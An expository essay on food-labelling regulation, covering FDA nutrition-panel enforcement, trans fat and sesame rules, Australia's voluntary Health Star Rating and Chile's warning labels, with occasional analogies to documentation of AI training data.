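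The first major redesign took even longer. The FDA proposed it in 2014 and finished the rules in May 2016. The new panel has a separate line for added sugars, larger type for calories and updated serving sizes. It drops the calories from fat that Congress had required in 1990 because, the FDA said, the type of fat now seemed more important than the total. The agency first gave large manufacturers until July 2018 to comply, then extended the deadline to January 2020. Manufacturers with less than $10 million in annual food sales had until January 2021. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which supported the changes, said the food industry had tried to undermine them.

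The panel had changed just as slowly when it was optional. Its 1973 format lasted, little changed, until 1994, and the compulsory format then lasted 26 years before large manufacturers had to replace it. In both periods companies had to use a format that only the FDA could change. Making the panel compulsory did make each revision a bigger undertaking, because almost every manufacturer had to reprint its labels, and those with sugary products could no longer drop the panel to avoid an unwelcome new line.

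## What the compulsory panel changed, and how well it was policed

After 1994 shoppers could expect a nutrition panel on nearly every packet, but the FDA did not check the figures before a product went on sale. Within months, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) that the FDA and USDA would test relatively few labels in a laboratory. It added that inspectors could not tell by looking at a label whether its figures were right.

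### Who answers for the figures

The manufacturer supplies the figures on the nutrition panel, and may take them from a laboratory, a trade association's database or software that adds up the nutrients in a recipe. The FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) recommends laboratory analysis but does not require it. Companies may submit their databases to the agency for review, but few foods depend on its approval.

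To test a label, the FDA takes 12 packages from 12 randomly chosen shipping cases of the same production lot. A laboratory analyses them as a single mixed sample, and the agency divides the result by the figure on the label. For calories, sugars, fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, the label fails if the answer is more than 120%. A food that declares 10 grams of sugar per serving may therefore contain 12:

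12 ÷ 10 = 1.20, or 120%, which passes

13 ÷ 10 = 1.30, or 130%, which fails

The labelling regulation (FDA, 2022) also allows for the normal variability of the laboratory method, so the agency would not act on a result barely above 12 grams. Because the laboratory tests a mixture of packets, a single packet may contain more than that even when the lot passes.

For vitamins, minerals, protein and fibre, a label fails when the food contains too little. This rule is stricter for nutrients the manufacturer added, because the manufacturer controls the dose. If a label lists 6 milligrams of vitamin C and the laboratory finds 4.8, a fortified drink fails, but an orange juice with only naturally occurring vitamin C passes.

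The tolerance is reasonable for a food that varies from batch to batch, but it makes the panel less useful for comparing foods. Suppose one cereal contains 12 grams of sugar and declares 10, while another contains 11 and declares 11. Both labels are within the tolerance, but a shopper who uses them to choose the cereal with less sugar will pick the one with more.

Inspectors check added sugars through records, because a laboratory cannot reliably distinguish the sugar a manufacturer put into a fruit yogurt from the sugar already in the fruit and milk. The regulation requires manufacturers of foods with both kinds of sugar to keep written records of what they added, retain them for at least two years, and show them to inspectors on request. If those records are missing, the food is misbranded regardless of what is on its label. Claims about where training data came from are similarly hard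 to check, because the source can seldom be determined from the finished model.

### The 48% figure

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer the nutrition panel as a warning to people who want similar labels for AI. They write that 48% of products randomly sampled in 1994 misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. They cite a 2015 article by Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling, but GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008) has fuller results. The FDA tested 300 randomly selected products in 1994 and did the same in 1996.

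| Nutrient | Outside the allowed range, 1994 | Outside the allowed range, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All nutrients together | 13% | 9% |
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |

The 48% is accurate, but it comes from the least accurate lines on the label in the worse of the two years. Since about nine in ten of all figures tested were within range, the figures for most other nutrients must have been much more accurate than those for vitamin A. A wrong figure does not imply that a company was dishonest, because the amount of a natural vitamin depends on soil and weather, and laboratories using different methods get different results. The 48% is a poor guide to whether shoppers could trust the lines for calories, fat and sodium, which mattered most to the purpose of the 1990 Act.

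The larger problem is that, as of 2008, the FDA had not randomly sampled nutrition labels since the 1990s. Officials told GAO that they had no plans to resume, citing limited resources and other priorities. The good overall results therefore come from the panel's first two years, when many companies had just worked out their figures, and may not hold for labels a decade later.

The FDA continued to test products it had reason to suspect. From 2000 to 2006 it found violations in 21% of 868 domestic samples and 28% of 783 imported ones. Inspectors often chose these products because something was obviously wrong, as when a candy bar's panel listed no fat or sugar, so the rates probably overstate how common errors were in shops. Some of the errors were still serious. Four of the ten infant formulas tested lacked nutrients that the law required.

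Testing on this scale could not have worried many manufacturers. The FDA tested 124 domestic products a year and had estimated in 1991 that its new rules would affect about 257,000 labels, so testing each label once would take about 2,000 years.

### Few checks and fewer penalties

Inspectors looked at far more labels than laboratories tested, but mainly during food safety inspections of factories. The FDA's guidance was to review at least three labels on each visit. Between 2001 and 2007 the number of domestic food firms rose from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number inspected fell from 14,721 to 14,566. The FDA's labelling office had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff working on food labels.

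Counts of reviewed labels can also overstate how much inspectors verified. Congressional appropriators, who set the FDA's budget, had told the agency to report by February 2006 on the accuracy of nutrition panels and on what it did about violations. In its response, the FDA implied that inspectors had checked more than 28,000 labels for inaccurate nutrition information in 14 months. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling* (2006), the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that inspectors had only checked whether the labels had a nutrition panel.

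When the FDA found a violation, it usually sent a letter. In fiscal years 2002 to 2007, it sent 463 warning letters that mentioned food labelling, more than half of them about dietary supplements. GAO counted 677 breaches of the misbranding law in these letters, of which only 84 concerned the format or content of nutrition information and 129 concerned unapproved health and nutrient claims.

Court action was rarer still. In the fiscal years 1998 to 2007, the FDA's cases led to 21 seizures and two injunctions over food labelling. One injunction stopped a supplement maker from advertising its products as drugs. The other was against Natural Ovens Bakery, after what the FDA described as 20 years of noncompliance. Shen and colleagues count two injunctions for 1998 to 2008, but GAO mentions a third shortly after its ten-year count ended, though the difference hardly affects their point.

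The FDA was tougher at the border, where it turned away 15,226 product entries with labelling faults in six years. The most common fault was missing required nutrition information, which an inspector can see without a laboratory test.

The FDA told GAO that it had many competing duties and that most misleading labels did not pose a high risk to health. GAO replied that the FDA had not done the research needed to know that. Both points have some merit. An agency that also polices contaminated food has good reason to give vitamin figures lower priority, but it then cannot offer much assurance that those figures are right.

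In *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, Heinzerling (2014) treats these failures as part of a system "far less committed to transparency than it seems". She blames tight budgets, the division of labelling among agencies with different missions, and food producers' influence over the rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), USDA once demanded data before it approved a nutrition label, but had apparently dropped random sampling and its laboratory testing requirements by the time of Heinzerling's 2015 article.

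Heinzerling wanted Congress to let ordinary citizens sue over violations, agencies to stop reassuring people that labels are accurate, and shoppers to read a label as they would a contract drafted by a stranger. She did not conclude that the government should require more disclosure, and she expected new labels on farming's environmental and social effects to have the same weaknesses as existing ones.

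Her account of the agencies is persuasive, but it does not explain why about nine in ten figures were within range in the 1990s. A likely reason is that anyone can buy a packet and send it to a laboratory, so a company that prints a false calorie count risks being caught by rivals, journalists and consumer groups as well as the FDA. This protection depends on outsiders being able to test the product, which a labelling law does not by itself ensure.

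### Suits by rivals and shoppers

Private lawsuits could in principle make up for weak public enforcement. The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue a competitor whose misleading claims have harmed it. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola under the act over a drink labelled as a pomegranate and blueberry blend. The drink was more than 99% apple and grape juice and only 0.3% pomegranate.

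Coca-Cola argued that the FDA's rules on juice names protected it from POM's suit. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that complying with those rules did not prevent a competitor from suing. Shen and colleagues call the case a success for POM, but the ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016. The FTC also pursued POM itself for claiming that pomegranate juice prevents disease.

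The dispute was about the front of the bottle. Competitors have less reason to sue over the nutrition panel, because they must show that they lost business because of the false statement, and few could trace lost sales to a rival's sodium figure.

Shoppers cannot sue under the federal labelling law, so they rely on state consumer laws such as California's Unfair Competition Law. Shen and colleagues judge that these suits are expensive and have done little overall to make food claims more reliable. Suits about the panel are harder still, because the 1990 Act bars states from imposing labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones. Some federal judges have therefore dismissed suits in which the shopper had not tested the food by the FDA's method. A shopper who finds more calories in an ice cream bar than the label states may need to test 12 bars for the suit to proceed.

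### Salad dressings before and after the law

Weak policing limited what the panel could achieve, but mostly accurate figures can still change what people buy. The best direct test of the move from optional to compulsory labels is *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000). Mathios, who co-wrote the cereal study, combined the nutrition information on salad dressings with supermarket scanner records of purchases before and after the 1990 Act took effect.

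Salad dressing was a good choice because, if unravelling worked for any product without a law, it should have worked for this one. Fat content varies greatly between brands, laboratories can measure it cheaply, and shoppers at the time had heard a lot about the dangers of fat.

Voluntary disclosure did work in part. Before the law, every low-fat dressing carried a nutrition label, while most of the fattier ones did not, so a shopper who took a missing label as a sign of high fat would usually have been right. Mathios considers this disclosure an important feature of the market.

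But the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and shoppers could not use a missing label to tell the fatty ones from the very fatty ones. Once the panel became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales.

In the five-product market, buyers valued the two non-disclosing sellers equally until a law let them tell the two apart. Compulsory labels similarly made the fattiest dressings look worse than a suspicious shopper had assumed, and the leaner unlabelled ones look better. With cereals, by contrast, shoppers could already infer almost everything from a missing fibre figure.

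Mathios's finding is good evidence against relying on unravelling alone, but it is less conclusive about the size of the law's effect. The early 1990s were the height of American enthusiasm for low-fat food, and some shoppers would probably have stopped buying the fattiest dressings anyway. The fall in sales need not have improved anyone's health, given later doubts about the advice to cut total fat. The panel gave people the information they wanted at the time, but whether it was worth acting on depended on whether the nutritional advice was sound.

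### Label readers and their diets

Estimates of how many people use the panel depend heavily on how they count occasional readers. In its response to GAO, the FDA reported that about 70% of adults look at the panel when they buy a food for the first time. GAO called this misleading, because 44% had answered "often" and 25% only "sometimes". Use seems to have fallen as the label became familiar. Williams and colleagues cite a USDA study which found that fewer people reported using the panel in 2005–06 than in 1995–96, and that the decline was particularly sharp among adults under 30.

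People who read labels tend to care more about their health to begin with, so simply comparing their diets with those of non-readers would count the effects of that concern as effects of the label. Jayachandran Variyam, an economist at USDA, tried to avoid this problem in two studies.

In *Nutrition Labels and Obesity* (2006), Variyam and John Cawley used a large national health survey to compare label users with non-users before and after the new panel appeared. If label users were always slimmer by the same amount, this comparison would remove that difference and leave the panel's effect. Among non-Hispanic white women, the new label was associated with lower body weight and less obesity. Variyam and Cawley valued this benefit at $63 billion to $166 billion over 20 years, far more than the regulations cost.

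These are large sums to base on one group of women. The method also assumes that nothing else changed the difference in weight between label users and non-users in those years, and that the new panel did not change who used labels. If the panel attracted women who were already losing weight, it would appear to have caused their weight loss.

Variyam's *Do Nutrition Labels Improve Dietary Outcomes?* (2008) has a neater design. Restaurant food was exempt from the panel, so he could compare what people ate at home, where most packages had labels, with what the same people ate elsewhere. A person's general interest in health should affect both. By this method, the labels increased label users' intake of fibre and iron. A simpler analysis that ignored the differences between people found effects on all but two of the panel's 13 nutrients. Most of that apparent benefit seems to have come from differences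 between people who read labels and people who don't.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), by Shangguan and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture. They pooled 60 studies from 11 countries that measured the effects of introducing labels on packages, menus or shelves. On average, labelling reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and total fat intake by 10.6%, and increased their vegetable intake by 13.5%. It had no clear effect on their intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains.

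In the pooled results, labels also reduced the sodium in products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat by 64.3%, but these figures come from four and three studies respectively. Shangguan and colleagues found no clear change in the calories, saturated fat or fibre in manufacturers' products, though few studies had measured these.

They also found no significant difference between voluntary and compulsory labels, but they measured a label's effect only where there was one. Before 1994, the salad dressings that most needed labels did not have them. A compulsory label can achieve more than a voluntary one, even if it works no better on any given package, because it reaches the packages whose makers would never have volunteered.

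### Trans fat

A mandatory label can change the product itself, as it did with artificial trans fat. This fat comes mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers liked because they were cheap, kept well and gave biscuits a good texture. In July 2003 the FDA announced that trans fat would have its own line on the panel from January 2006, so companies had two and a half years to decide whether to print a high figure or change the recipe.

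Many manufacturers changed their recipes, and the trans fat content of new food products fell markedly between 2005 and 2010. The FDA estimated that the average American's intake fell by 78%, from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. Vesper and colleagues, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reported in 2012 that blood levels of trans fat in white American adults had also fallen, by 58% between 2000 and 2009.

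The label was not the only pressure on companies in those years:

| Pressure | When | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Required line on the panel | Announced 2003, in force 2006 | Packaged food |
| Lawsuits against Kraft and McDonald's | 2003 to 2005 | Particular brands |
| New York City's ban | Adopted 2006, in full force 2008 | Restaurants |
| Federal decision against partially hydrogenated oils | 2015, with most uses ending by 2018 | Nearly all food |

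The federal ban came too late to explain the fall up to 2012. The local bans mostly affected restaurants, so they are unlikely to explain new recipes in supermarket food, although suppliers that had developed substitute oils for restaurants could also sell them to packaged-food companies. The effect of the lawsuits is harder to separate from that of the label. A California lawyer sued Kraft over the trans fat in Oreo cookies in May 2003 and dropped the case within weeks, after the company said it was working on the problem. McDonald's agreed in 2005 to pay $8.5 million over not properly telling customers that it had delayed a promised change of cooking oil. Both cases attracted publicity just as manufacturers were preparing for the new line.

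The label probably caused a large part of the change in packaged food, since it applied to every manufacturer at once and the timing fits. Nobody can say exactly how much, and the 64.3% in the meta-analysis is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled trial would give.

The compulsory panel did not cover restaurant food. In 2005 New York City's health department spent a year urging restaurants to give up trans fat voluntarily, with little result. *Cholesterol Control Beyond the Clinic* (Angell and colleagues, 2009) reported that about half of them used it before the city banned it, and less than 2% did afterwards. The voluntary appeal had failed, but the measure that succeeded was a ban rather than a disclosure rule.

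The new trans fat line could influence manufacturers even if few shoppers read it. Trans fat had acceptable substitutes, and a company that used them could print a zero. It could also advertise the absence of trans fat, but IFT's *Tracking Label Claims* reports that only 12% of products sold had a trans fat statement in a survey of 2006–07 labels. Sugar and salt are harder to remove without changing the taste, which may be why the panel had less effect on them.

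The zero was not always exact, because the FDA lets a label show 0 grams if a serving contains less than half a gram. The agency justifies this by the difficulty of detecting smaller amounts. Someone who eats three servings with 0.4 grams each consumes 1.2 grams, though the label shows none. The Regulatory Review reports that Heinzerling counts this among the officially approved statements that have become "outright lies". The threshold gave manufacturers a clear target and a reason to stop just below it.

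Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff argue in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels are usually better at filling gaps in information than at preventing harm to third parties. Trans fat is an information problem, because the person choosing the biscuit also bears the risk. Many faults in training data harm third parties, because the people in a badly chosen set of photographs are rarely the ones who decide to use it.

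### Sesame

Producers can also respond to a label by making the product worse for the people the label was meant to help. A 2021 federal law required food labels to declare sesame as a major allergen from January 2023. About 1.6 million Americans are allergic to sesame, and before the law they often could not tell whether a food contained it, because manufacturers could list it under a general term such as "spices".

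The law created a problem for bakeries that make seeded and plain bread on the same equipment, because stray seeds could end up in the plain loaves. A bakery that did not list sesame as an ingredient had to clean its lines well enough to keep the seeds out, even if the label warned that the bread "may contain" sesame. Such cleaning is difficult and expensive.

Some companies complied more cheaply by adding a small amount of sesame flour to the plain bread and listing it as an ingredient. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that the restaurant chain Olive Garden was doing this with its breadsticks, and that Wendy's and Chick-fil-A had added sesame to some of their buns. The FDA said it did not support the practice, but it was legal. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could eat.

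The law had given companies two ways to make the label match the food, and the cheaper one made the food worse. With trans fat, the cheapest way to avoid an embarrassing number on the label was to remove the ingredient. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to improve products when improving them is also the easiest way to comply.

A third response was to declare the allergen without adding it. In June 2024 the FDA warned Bimbo Bakeries, the largest commercial baker in the United States, for listing sesame or tree nuts on products whose recipes did not contain them. This resembles the defensive over-disclosure that Grossman described in share offerings. A label that lists every possible allergen protects the baker, but an allergic shopper can no longer use it to find safe bread.

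## Voluntary labels with a threshold for compulsion: US raw foods and Australian health stars

The U.S. Congress let shops provide nutrition information for raw fruit, vegetables and fish voluntarily, and told the government to require it only if too few shops did so. Australia and New Zealand later made a similar but looser arrangement with food manufacturers for a star rating on the front of packages.

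A similar bargain could suit dataset documentation. A government unsure whether developers will document their data by choice could see how many do before deciding whether to legislate. But the approach works only if someone defines "too few", keeps counting and acts on the result.

### Raw fruit, vegetables and fish

Congress gave the FDA a year to issue guidelines for shops, covering only the 20 fruits, 20 vegetables and 20 kinds of fish that Americans ate most often. After 30 months the agency had to report whether shops were in "substantial compliance". As long as they were, it had to check again every two years.

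The Act left the exact test to the FDA but required it to consider the size of the shops and their share of the market. The agency could not find substantial compliance if a significant number of shops had ignored the guidelines. Under the FDA's regulation, a shop complies if it provides nutrition information for at least 90% of the listed foods it sells. Compliance is substantial if at least 60% of the shops surveyed meet that standard. The agency judges produce and fish separately.

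This is a low bar. If 60% of shops labelled 90% of their listed foods and the rest labelled none, and all the shops were the same size, the share of listed foods with nutrition information would be:

0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, or 54%

Optional panels on packaged food had already done slightly better than that before Congress made them compulsory.

The consequences of failing the test were much stricter. The FDA had to propose compulsory rules as soon as it found that shops had fallen short, finish them six months later and bring them into force six months after that. If it missed the deadline for finishing them, the proposals would become final automatically, as they did for the panel on packaged food. Shops could therefore expect a compulsory rule within about a year of a failed survey. The rule itself would have been mild, since shops could have put up a sign or handed out a leaflet with average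 figures that the government had to supply.

The FDA has never used this power, and nutrition information for raw produce and fish is still voluntary. The threat was believable and complying was cheap, which probably helped persuade stores to take part. But a scheme that can pass with 54% coverage may leave many shoppers without the information.

### Raw meat and poultry

USDA set up a parallel scheme for raw meat and poultry in 1993. *Nutrition Labeling of Single-Ingredient Products and Ground or Chopped Meat and Poultry* (2010), published in the Federal Register by USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service, describes the test, which used the same percentages as the FDA's. At least 60% of the companies evaluated had to provide nutrition information, on the package or on a display, for at least 90% of the major cuts they sold.

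Surveys in 1996 and 1999 both found participation by shops below 60%. The agency's regulations then required it to begin making a compulsory rule, and it proposed one in January 2001. Almost nine years later, it published a second proposal because of the delay. It issued the final rule on 29 December 2010, which took effect on 1 March 2012 (Prepared Foods, *Nutrition Labeling on Meats*, 2012), more than twelve years after the second survey.

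The 1990 Act did not cover meat and poultry, so the deadlines Congress had set for produce and fish did not apply to them. Shops therefore had little reason to hurry. The agency reported that neither its label reviewers nor its investigators had noticed any increase in labelling since the surveys. This report relied on staff observations rather than a third survey, but nobody sent the agency contrary evidence.

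The final rule treats whole cuts and ground meat differently. For whole cuts, a sign in the shop is enough, because shoppers can see roughly how fatty a steak is and any given cut has much the same nutrients wherever they buy it. Ground meat needs a nutrition panel on each package, because its fat is spread evenly and hard to see, and the producer can set the fat level precisely. Small producers are exempt from this requirement, since the agency feared that labelling costs would drive some of them out of business.

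Many sellers of ground beef already gave shoppers some of this information. In a 2004 study by the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, 93% of ground beef packages stated the percentage of lean meat or fat. About 68% had a nutrition panel as well, and 25% gave the percentage alone. Voluntary disclosure worked better for ground beef than for whole cuts, probably because shoppers choose ground beef by its leanness and a package without the figure looks odd next to the others.

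Ground meat and whole cuts also need different kinds of checking. The agency said it would buy ground meat in shops and test it in a laboratory. It would not test whole cuts whose figures came from USDA's own nutrient database, because its staff could recognise the cut by sight.

### How a food earns its stars

The Health Star Rating is a front-of-package label that gives a food between half a star and five stars. Governments in Australia and New Zealand introduced it in June 2014, after developing it with the food industry, public health experts and consumer groups. Most packaged food in both countries must carry a nutrition information panel, so the rating is mainly an interpretation of facts already on the package.

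Companies calculate the rating themselves with an official online calculator. Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), the agency that develops the two countries' joint food code, outlines the method in its *Call for submissions* (2026). The company puts the food in one of six categories, adds points for energy, saturated fat, total sugars and sodium, and subtracts points for protein, fibre and the amount of fruit, vegetables, nuts and legumes. A table for the category converts the score into stars, with lower scores earning more stars.

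Suppose a cereal collects 14 points for energy, fat, sugar and sodium and earns 6 for fibre and protein. (These numbers are invented.) Its score is:

14 − 6 = 8

If the manufacturer removes enough sugar to lower the score by three points, to 5, the cereal may gain half a star or more. Adding fibre could have the same effect without changing the sugar.

The stars agree fairly well with official dietary advice. FSANZ tested the method on 21,675 Australian foods, using three stars as the cutoff. Of the foods that the dietary guidelines recommend, 85% scored three stars or more, and 73% of the foods that people should limit scored fewer than three. The rest of the foods to limit, including some crisps, snack bars and soft drinks, scored three stars or more, in some cases because sweeteners had replaced sugar.

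Shoppers can misread even a correct rating. The stars are for comparing similar foods, such as one yogurt with another, but two-thirds of consumers do not know this.

### The targets and the count

An independent review in 2019 recommended that the scheme stay voluntary for another five years, with targets. The reviewers thought it should become compulsory if fewer than 70% of the relevant products carried stars by then and the system was still performing well. The two countries' food ministers supported the recommendation but promised only to consider a mandate. Official figures from the Health Star Rating system (2026) and, for 2023, from SBS (2025), the Australian broadcaster, show how far manufacturers fell short of the targets.

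| Deadline | Target | Australian products with stars |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2023 | 50% | 32% |
| 14 November 2024 | 60% | 35% |
| 14 November 2025 | 70% | 39% |

In New Zealand, coverage rose from 33% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. An earlier official count found stars on 31% of Australian products and 21% of New Zealand products in June 2018, but it used a different method and covered a wider range of foods, so the figures are not comparable.

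Even the recent rise may be partly due to how officials count. The George Institute for Global Health, a research organisation that campaigns for compulsory stars, does its own count and put coverage at 37% in *Mandatory Health Star Ratings now on the agenda as packaged food industry* (2025). That was one point higher than the year before but below a peak of 40% in 2019. By either count, coverage is little more than half the scheme's final target.

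To measure coverage, FSANZ needed a list of every product that could carry stars. It obtained product lists from Australia's four largest grocery suppliers, removed duplicates and exempt foods, and arrived at 27,939 products. Using information from manufacturers and photographs taken in shops, it found stars on 10,764 of them. Outsiders could count documented datasets on a public repository in much the same way, but they can't do this for datasets that developers keep private, because they have no list of them.

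The official count gives every product equal weight, however well it sells. If popular products are more likely to carry stars, the 39% figure understates how often shoppers see stars. Ministers wanted stars across the whole food supply, including on slow-selling products, whereas Congress told the FDA to consider the market share of the shops that complied.

The threat of a mandate also gave any single company little reason to act. Reaching the 70% target would have required stars on about 8,800 more Australian products. A manufacturer with 100 unlabelled products could have raised national coverage by less than half a percentage point. It would have paid the full cost of its new labels and still faced a mandate if other companies did not add stars. A company with low-scoring products had even less reason to join, because if the target was missed, it would only have to adopt the label it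 was already avoiding, and not for several years.

### Which products carry stars

Manufacturers put stars mostly on products that score well. By one count, 54% of products scoring 3.5 stars or more display their rating, compared with 24% of those scoring below three. FSANZ also found that the ratings on Australian packages skewed high, with a median of 3.5 stars.

This is the selective disclosure that unravelling predicts at first, but it stopped well short of the predicted end. Imagine a shop with 100 products that score 3.5 or more and 100 that score below three. At the rates above, 46 of the good products and 76 of the poor ones have no stars. A shopper who picks up a package without stars and assumes it is one of the poor ones will be right 62% of the time:

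76 ÷ (46 + 76) = 0.62

In the cereal study of the 1980s, shoppers who suspected that a cereal with no fibre figure was low in fibre would almost always have been right, compared with 50% of the time for a coin toss. A missing star rating is much weaker evidence of a poor product, mainly because so many good products also have no rating.

Manufacturers may leave the stars off even a product that earns four, because printing them costs money and the reward seems small. Seven in ten consumers say they use the stars at least sometimes, and people in laboratory experiments choose healthier food when they see them. But FSANZ reports that in field experiments the stars had a limited effect on purchases, except among people already motivated to use them.

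Low coverage may partly explain this small effect, since shoppers cannot compare two yogurts if only one has a rating. In surveys, 62% to 79% of participants agreed that they would use the stars more if most products had them. But among people who said they were unlikely to use the stars, only 10% to 15% gave low coverage as a reason. A mandate would let shoppers compare products, but it might not persuade these people to do so.

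Some consumers also distrust the ratings, believing that companies can manipulate or buy them. At present an outsider cannot always check a rating from the package, because a company can earn points for fibre or fruit without stating how much the food contains. FSANZ examined 811 star symbols and found that 73% met all ten of its criteria for presentation, such as layout and typeface, but those checks could not show whether the number of stars was right. FSANZ's first proposal for a mandate would require companies to declare the fibre, calcium and fruit or vegetable content they used in the calculation.

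### The case for staying voluntary

An advantage of the voluntary scheme was that it spared companies the cost of changing labels they did not want to change. In its *Preliminary consideration of costs and benefits* (2026), FSANZ estimated that a mandate would require new labels on 34,466 products, at an average of A$3,120 to A$5,866 each, or A$108 million to A$202 million in total. The lower figure assumes that companies have five years to comply, and the higher one assumes twelve months. As with the American panel in 1994, much of the cost depends on the deadline. Calculating the rating takes about an hour per product.

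These costs would fall more heavily on small companies, which make up 86% of food and drink manufacturers in Australia and 88% in New Zealand. A small company has fewer sales to spread the cost of a new label across.

FSANZ argues that a mandate would probably be worth the money because it would pay for itself if it cut the health costs of overweight and obesity by 0.03% to 0.06% over ten years. This is a weak argument. Those costs are an estimated A$341 billion, so almost any national policy would need only a tiny percentage reduction to break even. The calculation doesn't show that stars would achieve that reduction, and it leaves out the cost of enforcement, public education and new recipes.

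Some companies that joined improved their products. FSANZ cites a 2020 study by Bablani and colleagues, who found that products carrying stars were more likely than products without them to gain at least half a star through a recipe change, by 6.5% in Australia and 10.7% in New Zealand. The largest changes were in sodium and sugar. Companies already planning healthier recipes may have been keener to join, which could explain some of the difference. The study also provides little evidence about the makers of the lowest-scoring foods, who could avoid showing a poor rating by leaving the stars off. A mandate would remove that option and might give them more reason to reformulate.

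The voluntary scheme was also easier to revise. Ministers agreed to a package of changes in December 2019, and they took effect in 2020. The compulsory American panel changed far more slowly. Once the star calculation is part of the food code, FSANZ will have to formally amend the code to change it. Some public health groups oppose a mandate because they want the calculation improved first or think a different label would work better.

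### Leaving a voluntary scheme

Revising a voluntary label is easy partly because companies that dislike the new version can drop it. Nutri-Score, a voluntary label used in several European countries, combines good and bad nutrients much as the stars do, but gives a letter from a green A to an orange E. Its designers later made the calculation stricter, and many drinkable yogurts and plant-based drinks got worse grades. In 2024 the dairy company Danone announced it would remove Nutri-Score from these products, arguing that the new method wrongly treated them like soft drinks. The Swiss supermarket chain Migros also decided to abandon the label that year.

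Danone may have had a fair objection to the grades. But a company that can leave a labelling scheme whenever its grade falls has some power over how strict the grading can be, even if it has no part in setting the rules.

Companies that run a labelling scheme themselves can set a lenient standard from the start. In 2009 a group of large American food manufacturers introduced Smart Choices, a green tick for the front of packages. Only products that met the programme's nutrition criteria could carry the tick, so shoppers never saw a bad result. Kellogg's Froot Loops, a cereal that was about 40% sugar by weight, qualified. The FDA warned that it would act against misleading front-of-package labels, Connecticut's attorney general opened an investigation, and the organisers suspended the programme that October, within months of its launch.

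The Health Star Rating avoided that flaw. Governments control the calculation, and a company that displays a rating must display the one its product earned, even if it is half a star. But governments let companies decide whether to display a rating.

### After the missed target

On 13 February 2026 the ministers considered the final count. In the *Food Ministers’ Meeting communiqué* (2026), they expressed concern that low uptake had limited the scheme's effectiveness and undermined trust in it. They agreed by majority to ask FSANZ to prepare a proposal to make the stars compulsory.

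They had saved some time by asking FSANZ to begin the preparatory work in July 2024, after the first target had been missed. Even so, FSANZ only opened its first public consultation in May 2026, and received more than 380 submissions, according to *Health Star Rating proposal progresses to the next stage*. Public health groups, academics and consumers mostly supported a mandate. The George Institute for Global Health (2026) called it the most important single step to improve the scheme's effect on public health. Most of the food industry preferred to keep the stars voluntary, though some companies thought a mandate would give them certainty and treat competitors equally.

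The second consultation began on 28 October 2026 and runs until 23 December. The draft rules would require stars, in a standard design and position, on most packaged foods that need a nutrition panel (FSANZ, *P1067 Health Star Rating System*). On 4 December, ministers planned an Australian publicity campaign for February to May 2027 to explain that the stars are for comparing similar foods (Food Processing, *Food Ministers' Meeting in December*, 2026).

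Ministers have not yet approved a mandate. In April, FSANZ (2026) published a timetable under which its board would decide in late April 2027 and notify ministers in May, but the second consultation has since started about six weeks later than planned. If a mandate is approved, companies would then have at least three years to change their labels, and shops would have two more years to sell old stock. On that schedule, the stars would not become compulsory before 2030, and packages without them could remain on sale until 2032.

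The long transition will save money and packaging, but it rewards companies that waited. A manufacturer that ignored the scheme from its launch in 2014 will have avoided the label for about sixteen years, with no penalty for missing the targets. Some other governments have required a label without trying a voluntary one first. FSANZ found that by November 2024, 15 countries had a compulsory front-of-package label, and in ten of them, including Chile and Mexico, it was a warning about nutrients such as sugar, fat or salt.

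## Chile and Mexico: compulsory warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require nationwide warnings on the front of packaged food. If a product contains too much sugar, sodium, saturated fat or energy, its maker must print a black octagon, like a stop sign, with the words "alto en" ("high in") and the name of whatever is in excess. A package can carry up to four. Chilean packages already had to list these amounts in a table, so the octagons mainly showed shoppers which amounts the government considered too high.

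### The limits and what follows from exceeding them

Chile's Congress approved the law in 2012, and the government announced the details in June 2015, a year before they took effect. According to Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, officials based the limits on American data about unprocessed foods, using the 90th percentile, a level that nine in ten of those foods do not exceed. The limits for solid food tightened in three stages:

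| Per 100 grams | June 2016 | June 2018 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 350 kcal | 300 kcal | 275 kcal |
| Sugars | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |

Drinks have separate limits, which for sugar were 6 grams per 100 millilitres at first and 5 grams from 2018. Because the limits apply to a fixed quantity, a manufacturer cannot avoid an octagonal warning label by declaring a smaller serving.

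The law covers only products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat, so plain oats need no warning even though they have more than 350 calories per 100 grams. Small producers had three extra years to comply, and the smallest firms were exempt until June 2026.

The law also bars schools from selling a product over any limit and companies from marketing it to children under 14. In 2018 the government banned television advertising of such products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., whatever the audience. Kellogg's Zucaritas, a sugared cereal, stayed over the limits for sugar and calories. The Global Food Research Program's *Chileans bought less sugar, salt, saturated fat, and calories* shows its Chilean box with two octagons and no cartoon mascot.

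### One cereal before and after

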